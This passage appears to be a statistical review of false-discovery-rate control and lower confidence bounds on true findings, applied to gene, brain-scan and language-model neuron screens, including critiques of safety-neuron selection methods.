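Two-sided tests on correlated neurons do not satisfy PRDS, so the main proof does not cover the usual neuron screen. However, Focused BH kept the FDR below its 10% target in both of the main simulations, even though Katsevich and colleagues could not confirm that all the conditions held there. BH followed by the same filter exceeded the target in both. The theorems also do not cover a filter on effect size, because they allow a filter to use only the list and the p-values, which do not determine how large a neuron's difference in activation is.

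On real data, Focused BH gave moderately fewer findings than BH followed by the filter. In a search for diseases linked to one genetic variant, the filter dropped a disease if a more specific diagnosis beneath it was also on the list. Such a filter favours specific diagnoses, which are more often null. Focused BH gave 24 diseases, compared with 28 for BH followed by the filter. In a search for biological processes linked to breast cancer outcomes, with a filter that removed redundant processes, Focused BH gave 15 processes, compared with 23.

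Focused BH loses more power if the filter removes many null units, because the estimate still counts them. Suppose the filter keeps one layer out of 28 equally large ones. For a list of the same length, the cut-off is 28 times stricter than with BH on that layer alone, so running BH on the layer is better. For filters that can't be replaced by running BH on a subset in this way, Katsevich and colleagues suggest replacing m × t with the average number of units that pass the filter when the labels are shuffled. A resampled version did well in their simulations, but they have no proof that it controls the FDR.

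### A bound for whatever the researcher picks

Researchers often can't specify the filter, because they decide which features are interesting while looking at them. Simultaneous bounds on the number of true findings hold for all subsets at once, so a researcher can choose a subset by any means, compute its bound, then change the subset and compute the bound again.

Blanchard, Neuvial and Roquain (2019), in *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control*, apply such bounds to gene activity in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom have a particular mutation. Out of more than 12,000 genes, BH at 5% lists 163 whose activity differs between patients with and without the mutation. A filter on effect size leaves 151. These are lower bounds on the number of real effects, at 90% confidence:

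| Set | Genes | Simes-based bound | Shuffling, Simes-shaped curves | Shuffling, beta curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genes that pass the filter | 151 | 79 | 114 | 127 |
| Activity differs in one direction | 124 | 62 | 88 | 100 |
| Activity differs in the other direction | 27 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Applying the 5% to the group of 27 would suggest one or two false entries, but none of the bounds guarantees more than seven real effects there. The other 20 may well be real too, but the data do not establish this with 90% confidence. The bounds for the two directions also add up to less than the bound for the full set (100 + 5 against 127), because a bound can count effects in the full set without assigning them to either direction.

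A simple bound shows how much stricter the cut-off must be when the researcher chooses the subset after the screen. For a set of s units chosen in advance, the expected number of null p-values below αk/s is at most αk, so the chance of k or more is at most α. If the researcher chooses the set afterwards, those k null units could come from any of the m units screened, so the cut-off has to be αk/m. For 100 features out of 32,000, this cut-off is 320 times stricter. The Simes-based bounds combine all values of k and so lose less power, but they never exceed the number of BH-listed units in the subset.

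### Sets and cut-offs fixed in advance

Bounds for one preset set don't have that drawback, but they fail badly if the researcher chooses the set after looking at the p-values. Blanchard and colleagues give an example with 500 null units and the simple bound for ten units, with k = 5 and 95% confidence. The cut-off is 0.05 × 5/10 = 0.025. In a preset group of ten, the researcher can be 95% confident that at most four of the units with p-values below 0.025 are null. In the example, the researcher instead applies the bound to the ten units with the smallest p-values. Usually all ten are below the cut-off, because 500 null units produce 12.5 p-values below 0.025 on average. The researcher then concludes that at least six of the ten are real, although all of them are null. The bound is correct about 0.5% of the time instead of 95%.

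Counting bounds have the same weakness. Suppose a model has 28 layers of 1,000 neurons, and the researcher reports the bound for whichever layer has the most p-values below 0.05. If the tests are independent and no neuron has an effect, any one layer has a positive bound about 5% of the time, but the best of the 28 has one about 76% of the time. The researcher can correct for this by allowing each layer an error rate of 0.05/28. This widens the margin from about 11 p-values per layer to about 20, a fairly small loss in exchange for being able to pick any layer, or add up the bounds for several, after seeing the results.

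Blanchard and colleagues do something similar with neighbouring genes on chromosome 19. They found nothing in groups of ten genes, but after merging adjacent groups they obtained a lower bound of six real effects in one stretch of 80 genes. The two shuffling bounds were zero for that stretch. Blanchard and colleagues offer this result only as an illustration, because their bound for each group assumes independent tests.

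A preset bound can still be informative about a subset chosen after the screen. If at least 84 of 620 features are real, any 600 of them include at least 64 real ones, since dropping 20 features removes at most 20 real ones. This subtraction is an example of what Tran and colleagues call interpolation. For the top 100 features, it gives a lower bound of zero, because the 520 dropped features could include all 84 real ones.

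### Following the bound down a ranked list

Researchers with a ranked list usually want to know how far down to go. They can compute a simultaneous bound for the top one, the top two and so on, then stop wherever they like. For the 163 leukaemia genes, the upper bound on the share of false findings is 48% with the Simes-based method and 23% with shuffling and Simes-shaped curves. A researcher who wanted at most 10% could keep the longest top section of the list whose bound meets that limit.

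For the Simes-based bounds, computing the bound for one set takes time proportional to its size after some initial work, so computing each point of a full curve from scratch for a million neurons would take about 500 billion steps. Durand (2025), in *Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion*, speeds up the calculation for bounds built from regions that are either separate or nested, such as layers that contain clusters of features. The algorithm updates the bound as each unit is added, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of units instead of its square. In one experiment, this and a second shortcut made the calculation 33,000 times faster. Units can be added in any order, for example by effect size instead of p-value.

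### FDR methods that leave some choice

Some FDR methods allow a limited choice of subsets. The knockoff filter, for example, compares each feature with a decoy copy. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* proves that the researcher may keep any subset of the knockoff list with at least (1 + d)/q entries, where q is the FDR level and d is the number of decoys that score higher than their originals by at least the list's threshold. With q = 10% and d = 4, the researcher may keep any 50 of the listed features. An improved version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction also gives a choice of sets, but its lists are shorter than those from BH. On 4,919 gene tests at 5%, it lists 677 genes, while BH lists 1,340.

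Researchers using BH gain almost no such freedom. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, constructs a "closed BH" that never lists fewer units than BH and lists 1,412 on the same data. The researcher may only swap entries for an equal number of others with similar p-values, and may not return to the original BH list after seeing the new one. Goeman calls this freedom "essentially negligible". In a screen of 32,000 features, closed BH also adds practically nothing to lists shorter than about 179 entries, the square root of 32,000.

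### Exploratory work and fixed pipelines

Simultaneous bounds suit exploratory work on neurons better than BH does. A researcher who reads through features and follows up whatever looks promising can't specify a filter in advance, so an FDR figure for the final selection would mean very little. When effects are weak, the lower bound on true findings in a small selection will often be zero, which means the screen alone does not support the selection.

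Focused BH is the better choice for a pipeline with every step fixed beforehand, such as *Tripwire*'s, which filters neurons after BH. It usually selects more units than a 95% bound can support. It also limits the average proportion of false findings, which is useful to a team that runs the same pipeline on many models.

When new prompts are easy to obtain, researchers can choose 100 features by any means they like and still use ordinary BH, provided they test only those features on new prompts independent of the first batch. Because the set is fixed before the new data arrive, m is 100 instead of 32,000. At q = 10%, a single feature needs a p-value of at most 0.001 to make the list on its own, compared with about 0.000003 in the original screen.

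## Comparisons on simulated and biological data

A counting bound can yield several times as many findings as BH on the same data. Most of that difference disappears when both methods allow the same share of false findings.

### Simulations with independent tests

De Uña-Álvarez simulated screens of 1,000 and 10,000 independent two-sided tests, with 5,000 runs per setting. On average, 0%, 10% or 20% of the tests had real effects. Even the weakest real effects had a mean score of 2.2, which a single test at the 5% level detects 61% of the time. The effects in the earlier examples were much weaker, with a mean score of 1.

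The table covers screens of 1,000 tests with about 100 real effects, a cut-off of 0.05 and 95% confidence. The "L list" again contains the L smallest p-values, with L computed here from Storey's estimate of the share of null units. The simulation did not include BH, so the last column comes from the limiting formula for large screens.

| Mean score of real effects | Runs in which the bound held | Real effects on the L list | FDR of the L list | Real effects BH at 5% would find |
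|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 96% | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| 3.4 | 96% | 73% | 8% | 67% |
| 4.5 | 96% | 86% | 1.4% | 95% |

With the weakest effects, the L list finds three times as many real effects as BH at 5% would, but about a fifth of its entries are false. BH at q = 23% would give the same results here, with an FDR of 21% and 38% of the real effects found. Both rules keep the top of the same ranking of p-values, so lists of the same length are identical. With the strongest effects, the L list is stricter than BH and misses more real effects.

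De Uña-Álvarez remarks that FDR control at 5% would have done poorly with weak effects. That is true, but a researcher who accepts an FDR of 21% could have run BH at a higher level. With the counting method, the researcher does not choose the FDR, which ranged from about 1% to 25% across the simulations, depending on the effects, the number of tests and the cut-off. With 10,000 tests and weak effects it was 25%, and the list contained 43% of the real effects. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 in the smaller screen reduced the FDR to 13% and the share of real effects found to 27%. De Uña-Álvarez considers it an advantage that the FDR adapts in this way. This may help researchers who do not know what level to set, but they then have to estimate the FDR afterwards.

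The simulations confirm that the bound holds when its assumptions do. They are less informative about a search for rare features, because a tenth of the simulated tests have real effects. If only 100 of 10,000 features had real effects, again with a mean score of 2.2, then by the same formulas the bound would be about 20, and the L list would contain about 13 real effects and 7 false positives. BH at 5% would find about one real effect.

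### Simulations with correlated tests

Preusse and colleagues compared bounds in screens of only 100 tests, at 80% confidence, with 10,000 runs per setting. When the tests were independent and the effect size was correctly specified, their bound for a set fixed in advance was higher than Goeman and Solari's for mean scores up to about 5, and generally lower for stronger effects. The gain was modest; with 50 real effects of mean score 4, their bound averaged 48.9, compared with 44.7 for Goeman and Solari's.

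Correlation caused more problems. Preusse, Vesely and Dickhaus, in *Supplementary Material for "Confidence bounds for the true discovery proportion"*, also tested Meinshausen and Rice's bound, which scans all cut-offs. With 10 real effects among 100 tests and a correlation of 0.3 between all tests, the bound exceeded the true number in more than 20% of runs at every effect size they tried. It stayed valid with 90 real effects. It also failed in one setting with 10 real effects and independent tests, so correlation is not the only cause. Their own bound failed for weak effects when nearly all the tests had real effects, unless they chose a more cautious version. They report no such failures for the Simes-based bound.

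A search for a few refusal features is closer to the case with 10 real effects, which is a concern if the counting bound is computed without shuffling. However, correlation in most neuron screens is probably less severe than a constant 0.3 between all pairs, and 100 tests are very few.

Vesely and colleagues compared several versions of their sum test on 1,000 simulated tests with correlations from 0 to 0.9. The error rate stayed under control. When real effects were rare, sums that a few tiny p-values can dominate, such as the harmonic mean, did best. Fisher's sum of logarithms, which gives more weight to moderate p-values, did better when many tests had real effects, a pattern that also holds for counting.

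### Breast cancer genes

De Uña-Álvarez also reanalysed data from 15 patients with hereditary breast cancer, seven with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight with one in BRCA2, to find which of 3,170 genes differ in activity between the two groups. There were 606 p-values below 0.05, compared with about 159 expected if no gene differed. Storey's method estimates that 68% of the genes do not differ between the groups.

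The comparison includes adaptive BH, which multiplies BH's estimate of the share of false findings by the estimated share of null units and so allows a longer list.

| Rule | Genes listed | Estimated share of false entries |
|---|---|---|
| BH at 5% | 94 | at most 3.4% |
| Adaptive BH at 5% | 159 | at most 5% |
| L list, cut-off 0.01 | 235 | 7.2% |
| L list, cut-off 0.05 | 480 | 14.5% |

De Uña-Álvarez presents the jump from 94 to 480 as an illustration of how counting can enlarge the number of findings. But the longest list has an estimated 69 false entries, and its estimated false share is almost three times the level given to adaptive BH. The 480th smallest p-value is 0.0324, so the estimate is

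0.676 × 3,170 × 0.0324 / 480 ≈ 14.5%.

Adaptive BH uses this same estimate and takes the longest list for which the estimate does not exceed q. At q = 14.5% it would therefore also list at least 480 genes. Plain BH would list that many at q = 21.4%. The increase from 94 to 159 genes comes from estimating the share of null genes, and the further increase to 480 entirely from tolerating more error.

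The counting method gives 95% confidence that at least 480 of the 606 genes with p-values below 0.05 differ between the groups. BH gives no such bound, and Goeman and Solari's Simes-based bound for the same genes can be at most 94, the number of genes BH selects at the 5% level.

That statement assumes independent tests, but the genes were measured in the same 15 patients. De Uña-Álvarez leaves dependent tests to future work. The variance formula for correlated tests gives a rough idea of how much dependence could lower the bound. The cautious version of the bound, with π0 = 1, is 427. If the indicators of small p-values had an average correlation of 0.01, it would fall to about 330. It would reach zero at an average correlation of about 0.15, which for normal scores means a typical correlation between genes of roughly 0.5. The exact figure of 480 is therefore doubtful, but the conclusion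 that many genes differ is fairly safe. Shuffling the patients' labels would avoid the independence assumption, and the 6,435 ways to assign seven of the 15 patients to the BRCA1 group are enough to do this.

Unlike the simulations, the gene data have realistic correlations and a realistic mix of effect sizes, but nobody knows which of the 480 genes are true findings. The estimate of 69 false entries comes from the same p-values as the list, so it is not an independent check. With a language model, a researcher could test the listed neurons again on new prompts and count how many findings replicate.

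### Mussel proteins

The second data set is closer to the case where a lower bound looks most useful. It compares 261 proteins in the eggs of two lines of a marine mussel. Of the p-values, 26 were below 0.05, twice the 13 expected by chance. Neither BH at 5% nor adaptive BH listed any proteins. The counting bound was between 7 and 10, depending on how de Uña-Álvarez estimated the share of null proteins.

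The estimated FDR for the list of ten is 23%, so two or three entries are probably false. Because the tenth smallest p-value is 0.0111, adaptive BH at about 23%, or plain BH at 29%, would also list at least ten proteins. Few researchers would set the level that high, and judging by the reported p-values, plain BH would still list nothing at 10%. If the counting bound is correct, an empty BH list would have been misleading here.

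This bound is fragile. The cautious version is 7, and it falls to zero if the indicators have an average correlation of about 0.015. For normal scores, a typical correlation of 0.17 between proteins would be enough to cause this, and proteins measured in the same eggs could easily be that correlated. The excess over chance is only 13 p-values, compared with almost 450 in the breast cancer data, so there is little room for extra variance.

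Like the mussel data, a neuron screen with an empty BH list would often have a small excess that a modest correlation could explain.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers test each voxel for a difference between two conditions, then group adjacent voxels with high scores into clusters. Neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated, partly because researchers smooth the images before testing.

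Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis*, compared Simes-based bounds with bounds that adapt to the dependence in the data. Because each person's difference between the two conditions should be as likely to be positive as negative in an inactive voxel, they randomly flipped its sign for each person instead of shuffling labels. They used 1,000 sign patterns, including the original.

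In one data set, 140 people listened to voices and other sounds, and in the other, 13 people judged whether pairs of words or invented words rhymed. The table gives 95% lower confidence bounds on the share of active voxels in selected clusters. The bounds in the last column use curves shaped like the thresholds of higher criticism.

| Data | Voxels in cluster | Simes-based | Sign flips, Simes-shaped curves | Sign flips, higher-criticism curves |
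|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 40,094 | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Voices | 408 | 24% | 37% | 0% |
| Voices | 187 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Rhymes | 34,115 | 38% | 89% | 84% |
| Rhymes | 1,546 | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |

The improvement from 38% to 89% raises the guaranteed number of active voxels in that cluster from about 13,000 to 30,400. The gains in the smaller clusters are less impressive, and 7% of 187 voxels is only 13.

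The last column matters more for weak effects. In theory, higher criticism is better at detecting many weak effects when the tests are independent. On the brain data, its curves detected nothing in the three smaller clusters and did worse than the plain Simes-based bound in the cluster of 408 voxels. In simulations by Andreella and colleagues, the curves lost power as the correlation rose. The reason is probably the same one that made the simple counting bound fail under correlation.

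Brain scans, like neuron screens, involve a huge number of correlated tests and relatively few independent units. But smoothing the scans spreads each effect over many neighbouring voxels, and the largest cluster in the voice data covers almost a quarter of the 168,211 voxels. A quarter of a model's neurons are unlikely to be specific to refusal, so the high percentages probably won't apply to neuron screens. The finding that Simes-based bounds can be very conservative under strong dependence is more likely to apply.

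### A check on data without effects

Andreella and colleagues also tested their bounds on scans of 103 people at rest. They invented six schedules of stimuli that the participants never saw, and for each schedule drew two random groups of 20 people 100 times, so any positive bound was an error. In most settings there were no errors with the Simes-based bound. The error rates of the permutation bounds were compatible with the intended 5%, but with 100 draws this only means that they lay between about 1% and 9%.

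The permutation bounds could hardly have failed this test, because both groups were drawn at random from the same people, which makes every labelling equally likely, as the method assumes. The analyses of voices and rhymes instead assume that each person's difference is symmetric around zero in inactive voxels. Andreella and colleagues chose to compare two groups because earlier work using sign flips had found asymmetric errors in these scans.

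The check is more informative about methods that do not use permutations, and it would be easy to repeat on a language model. A researcher could repeatedly split benign prompts at random into two groups and run the whole screen on each split. This would show how often BH returns a list, and how often a counting bound that assumes independence is positive, when there is nothing to find and the neurons have their real correlations. It would not reveal problems caused by differences in template or prompt source between the groups, since a random split removes those differences.

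### BH and the bounds on the same brain map

Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2022) compare BH with several bounds in *Notip*. Their method, also called Notip, learns the shape of the curve from sign flips of a separate data set, then sets its maximum height from sign flips of the data under study. They applied it to 36 comparisons between experimental conditions, with 25 to 120 people in each.

In one comparison, BH at 10% selected 13,814 voxels. For the bounds, Blain and colleagues looked for the largest set with at most 10% false entries at 95% confidence, and they also computed a bound for the BH list itself:

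| Method | Largest set with at most 10% false | Upper bound on false share of the BH list |
|---|---|---|
| Simes-based | 2,023 voxels | 61% |
| Sign flips, Simes-shaped curves | 3,255 voxels | 45% |
| Notip | 5,762 voxels | 25% |

The BH list is more than twice as long as the largest set from Notip because BH gives a weaker guarantee. The 25% is an upper bound on the proportion of false findings in the list, not an estimate, so at least about 10,400 of its voxels are active, at 95% confidence. The Simes-based method gives a bound of 61% for the same list, so much of the apparent uncertainty comes from the method used to bound it. A researcher who has already run BH can add such a bound without giving up any findings.

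Across the 36 comparisons, Notip's sets were on average about 40% larger than the Simes-based ones and 20% larger than those from sign flips with Simes-shaped curves. However, on a separate data set with only 17 people, Notip did substantially worse than the Simes-shaped curves.

There is no formal proof that the same data can validly be used both to learn the curve and to apply it. Blain and colleagues tried this in 1,000 simulations, using separate rounds of sign flips for the two steps. The share of false findings exceeded the 10% limit in five runs, compared with the 50 allowed under the guarantee. For neurons, one could perhaps avoid the problem by learning the curve from another set of prompts on the same model.

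### Large clusters, small clusters and the shape of the curve

Andreella, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations*, objected that Blain and colleagues had not used their method, pARI, with its recommended "shift" of 27. With this shift, the curve stays at zero for the 27 smallest p-values and can then rise more steeply. On the same 36 comparisons, pARI with this shift usually found larger sets than Notip, and took about one minute, compared with 42 for Notip.

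The result reverses for small sets. Peyrouset, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Cluster Size Matters*, added a 37th comparison and raised the score a voxel needs to belong to a cluster, which leaves smaller clusters with stronger signal. The following lower bounds on the share of active voxels are for one cluster as it shrinks:

| Minimum score | Voxels left | Simes-based | Notip | pARI, shift 27 |
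|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 956 | 30% | 66% | 75% |
| 3.5 | 355 | 46% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 138 | 79% | 90% | 78% |
| 4.5 | 26 | 88% | 92% | 0% |

The last row has to be zero because a shift of 27 rules out any finding in a set of 27 voxels or fewer. But when Peyrouset and colleagues ranked all voxels in this comparison by score, pARI was worse than the plain Simes-based bound for all sets of fewer than 800 voxels. With a minimum score of 5, the Simes-based method and Notip both gave bounds of 100% for all 481 clusters in the 37 comparisons, while pARI gave no useful bound for clusters smaller than about 37 voxels.

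The researcher has to choose the shift before looking at the data, as with the cut-off of a counting bound. Someone who expects refusal to involve thousands of neurons could reasonably choose a large shift. But if refusal depends on only a dozen features, the bound for those dozen will always be zero with that shift, however strong their effects are.

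## Screens that compare activations between kinds of prompt

When researchers compare every neuron's activations on harmful and benign prompts, a few hundred prompts of each kind can be enough to detect a difference in almost every neuron. BH then selects most of the neurons, and a lower bound counts most of them as true findings. Both methods become useful again if researchers test whether each difference exceeds a chosen size, rather than whether there is any difference.

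### A screen of a million neurons

Zhao and colleagues use their screen to build a defence against prompts that get around a model's refusals. They look for neurons that are more active on harmful requests, then hold those neurons at their average activation on such requests while the model writes its answer. This triggers the refusal behaviour that the model learned in training.

They use three sets of 200 prompts: harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench, ordinary instructions from Alpaca and exam questions from MMLU. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of every prompt and select neurons in four steps:

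1. keep the neurons whose average activation is higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions;
2. run Welch's t-test on each neuron and apply BH at 5% across all layers;
3. discard a neuron if its average on exam questions lies more than halfway from its ordinary average to its harmful average;
4. rank the rest by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request activates the neuron more than a random ordinary instruction does, and keep the top 1,000 or 2,500.

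The third step removes neurons that are active on demanding prompts in general. Zhao and colleagues explain that the fourth uses a fixed number of neurons because harmful and ordinary prompts differ statistically "on almost every neuron", so no AUROC threshold separates a distinct group.

That remark also means that BH makes little difference. If 90% of the 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B pass, the BH cut-off is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, close to the uncorrected 0.05. With 200 prompts of each kind, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 standard deviations, so a neuron passes with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. For normally distributed activations, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The top 2,500 neurons almost certainly score far higher, so the final list would probably be the same without BH. Even Bonferroni would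 only exclude neurons with an AUROC below about 0.65.

A lower bound has the same problem. If 90% of the p-values are below 0.05, the counting bound is about 900,000 for independent tests. An average correlation of 0.01 between the indicators of small p-values, which reduced the bound to zero when effects were weak, would still leave it above 860,000 here. But knowing that at least 860,000 neurons respond to harmfulness tells us little about refusal. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that removing less than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer can break a model's refusals.

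Filtering after BH normally costs a researcher the FDR guarantee, but here there are few null neurons to select by mistake. The more serious gap is that no experiment shows what BH contributes. Zhao and colleagues compare their selection with one based on probe weights, holding the chosen neurons at their harmful level on every prompt. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point benchmark of general helpfulness:

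| Selection | Neurons | Attacks that succeed | MT-Bench score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0% |
| Probe weights, z-score above 3 | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| Four-step screen, top 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
| Four-step screen, top 2,500 | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

They conclude that FDR control and the filter on exam questions improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. However, the two selections differ in every step and in the number of neurons, so the improvement could come entirely from the AUROC ranking or the filter. The screen takes only about a minute and a half per model, so it would be quick to run it again without BH and compare the two lists to see whether BH changes anything.

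### Testing for a difference of useful size

A better null hypothesis here is that a neuron's average on harmful prompts exceeds its average on benign prompts by at most 0.5 standard deviations. With 200 prompts of each kind, the test score is approximately

(observed difference in standard deviations − 0.5) / 0.1.

An observed difference of 0.8 gives a score of 3 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. BH and the counting bounds apply to these p-values as before, but a true finding is now a neuron whose real difference is above 0.5. The researcher must choose this limit before looking at the data. A limit of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, so it is still fairly lenient.

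The next table shows typical results for an invented screen of a million neurons with independent tests. The true differences are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. No neuron has a difference of exactly zero, and about 159,000 have a difference above 0.5. The lower bound is based on the number of p-values below 0.01.

| Prompts of each kind | BH at 5%, null "no difference" | BH at 5%, null "at most 0.5" | 95% lower bound on differences above 0.5 |
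|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 385,000 | 19,000 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 677,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| 2,000 | 899,000 | 124,000 | 116,000 |
| 20,000 | 968,000 | 147,000 | 138,000 |

With the usual null hypothesis, the list grows towards the whole model as the researcher adds prompts. All 968,000 entries in the last row are true findings, so the FDR is zero, but the list is useless. With the new null hypothesis, both the length of the list and the bound approach 159,000.

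A real difference of 0.6 is a weak effect here because it is only one standard error above the limit with 200 prompts of each kind, and half a standard error above it with 50. This is why the lower bound exceeds the number of neurons on the BH list in the first row. With more prompts, the BH count rises to match the bound and then exceeds it.

Both methods are conservative here, because most null neurons are far below the limit and almost never produce a small p-value. In the row for 200 prompts, the bound subtracts 10,000 to account for p-values below 0.01 that arise by chance, but fewer than 200 null neurons have one. The share of false entries on the BH list is about 0.1% instead of 5%. With some dependence between indicators, at an average correlation of 0.01, the bound would still be about 49,000, down from 65,000.

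Shuffling the prompt labels simulates no difference between the two kinds of prompt, so the procedure needs a small change. The researcher first subtracts 0.5 standard deviations from each neuron's activations on harmful prompts and then shuffles the labels. This is reasonable if activations on harmful prompts otherwise have the same distribution as those on benign prompts.

### Fixed cut-offs

Some pipelines choose safety neurons without computing p-values. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) select them separately for eight languages. For each neuron, they take the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They select the neuron if this difference is more than two standard deviations above the average difference in its layer, or if Cohen's d, the difference divided by the neuron's own standard deviation,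 is above 1.

The first rule always selects some neurons, whatever the prompts contain. If the differences in a layer are roughly normal, about 2.3% of the neurons are more than two standard deviations above the average. The rule would select around 24,000 "safety neurons" in Qwen2.5-7B even if the prompt labels were assigned at random.

Requiring Cohen's d above 1 is a much better rule if there are enough prompts. With 200 of each kind, the threshold is about five standard errors above 0.5, so we would expect fewer than one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B to pass even if every neuron had a real difference of exactly 0.5. With only 20 prompts of each kind, more than a thousand neurons with no real difference would pass. Liang and colleagues accept neurons that meet either rule, so a strict limit on Cohen's d does not exclude neurons that pass the first rule.

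*NeST* standardises probe weights within each layer and applies a z-score cut-off, so a neuron can stand out even in a layer that carries hardly any information about harm. With a cut-off of 3, the probe in Zhao and colleagues' comparison selected 9,664 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas normally distributed weights would give about 2,900. The excess could come from real safety neurons or from the tendency of probe weights to include a few large values, and z-scores cannot be used to tell which.

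### Knockoffs for features

The t-tests above look at one neuron at a time. A knockoff test asks a harder question: does a feature carry information about the label that the other features do not? Enkhbayar applied this test to the small language model Pythia-70M, looking for features that carry the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 32,768 features in one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. That choice does not use the sentiment labels, so it does not undermine the FDR guarantee, but it leaves out most rare features. The test then has four steps:

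1. generate a decoy for each feature, with the same correlations to the other features as the original but no access to the labels;
2. train one classifier on all 1,024 originals and decoys;
3. compute W for each feature, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight;
4. find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and list the features with W ≥ t.

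A null feature is interchangeable with its decoy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t is therefore an estimate of the number of null features above t. With q = 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The rule for choosing t implies that 11 features were at or below −0.158, which gives an estimated false share of (1 + 11)/129, or 9.3%.

Enkhbayar misreads the 10% as a cap on the share of false features in this particular list, but we can calculate such a cap from the same coin-flip property. A fair coin gives more than 21 heads before the twelfth tail in less than 5% of trials. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 21 of the 129 features (16%) are false and at least 108 are real. Across the whole screen, W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, so it was negative for at most 180.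 A similar calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 119 of the 512 carry information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar reports neither bound. Both have the great advantage of needing no extra margin for correlated features. The decoys reproduce the correlations between features, so in theory the signs of the null features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, however strong those correlations are.

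This requires that exchanging any set of features with their decoys leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. Enkhbayar draws the decoys from a normal distribution, but the activations of a sparse autoencoder are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked feature is active on only 5.2% of the sentences, while its decoy has a non-zero value on every sentence. Because the decoys copy only the linear correlations, a null feature that has a nonlinear relationship with a real one can beat its decoy. Its W is then no longer equally likely to be positive or negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges this Gaussian approximation in the abstract, but lists FDR control without any assumption of normality among the paper's contributions. One could test how much the approximation matters by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known set of features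 and counting the false findings.

The test results do not justify Enkhbayar's further conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features "represent noise or spurious correlations". A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak. It can also be null in this test while clearly tracking sentiment, if a near-duplicate carries the same information. Near-duplicates also make the test less powerful, because the decoys must then be very similar to the originals. The decoys are random, and Enkhbayar reports results for only one draw.

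*NeuCEPT* (2022) guarantees an FDR bound for neurons rather than features. It uses a selection procedure whose FDR is at most q for a certain set of neurons in each layer, then proves that the critical neurons include this set. Any selected neuron that isn't critical is therefore also outside the set and already counted as a false discovery, so the FDR for critical neurons is at most q. *NeuCEPT* calls this a precision guarantee, but it also concerns the average over repetitions.

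### At least seven of eleven features

No screen of safety neurons discussed here reports a lower bound on the number of true findings. The closest example uses features of a language model to study survey answers. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, fed the answers to Google's Gemma 2 2B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active on at least one token of each answer. One data set has 1,033 answers from an experiment in which participants saw one of two versions of a tweet. Carlson tested whether each of 12,005 features was active in a larger share of one group's answers than the other's.

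The method controls the probability of k or more false findings. For k = 5, it works as follows:

1. subtract each feature's average, then multiply everything from one answer by the same random number;
2. add up the results for each feature, which gives a set of scores without real effects but with the original correlations;
3. record the fifth-largest score;
4. repeat 10,000 times and use the 95% quantile of the recorded scores as the cut-off.

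Eleven features passed. With 95% confidence, at most four are false, so at least seven are real. Carlson sets the number of false findings to allow for at four and calculates the cut-off from it, which reverses De Uña-Álvarez's counting bound, where that number is calculated from a fixed cut-off.

Carlson publishes the scores of the eleven features, which makes a rough comparison with BH possible:

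| Method | Features listed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No false findings, 95% confidence | 2 | both real |
| BH at 5% | 2 | average false share at most 5% |
| BH at 10% | 8 | average false share at most 10% |
| At most four false findings, 95% confidence | 11 | at least 7 real |

The BH rows are calculated from the published scores, using normal p-values and assuming that there are not unusually many features just below Carlson's cut-off. On the same assumption, the Simes-based lower bound could not exceed two. Here the lower bound clearly adds information when the effects are modest and the tests are dependent. It may still count the same idea more than once, because several of the eleven features respond to mentions of an article and may be near-duplicates.

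The guarantee is only asymptotic. For k = 1, Carlson's theory requires (ln pn)⁵/n to be close to zero, where p is the number of features and n the number of answers. This ratio is about 1,100 in this data set, and the requirement is stricter for larger k. Such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, but a simulation with the real correlations would be more reassuring than the theorem.

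In a second data set, 503 people completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". For each of 3,915 features, Carlson tested the null hypothesis that the feature has zero probability of being active, and reported 818 discoveries. But features that were never active had already been removed, so every remaining null hypothesis was already false. Carlson's shorter list, of the eleven features whose confidence intervals lie entirely above 20%, is more useful. With 95% confidence, at most four of all the intervals are wrong, so at least seven of these eleven features occur in more than 20% of answers. Someone screening neurons needs the same kind of result, a lower bound on the number of effects above a minimum size.

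### The search for visual safety neurons

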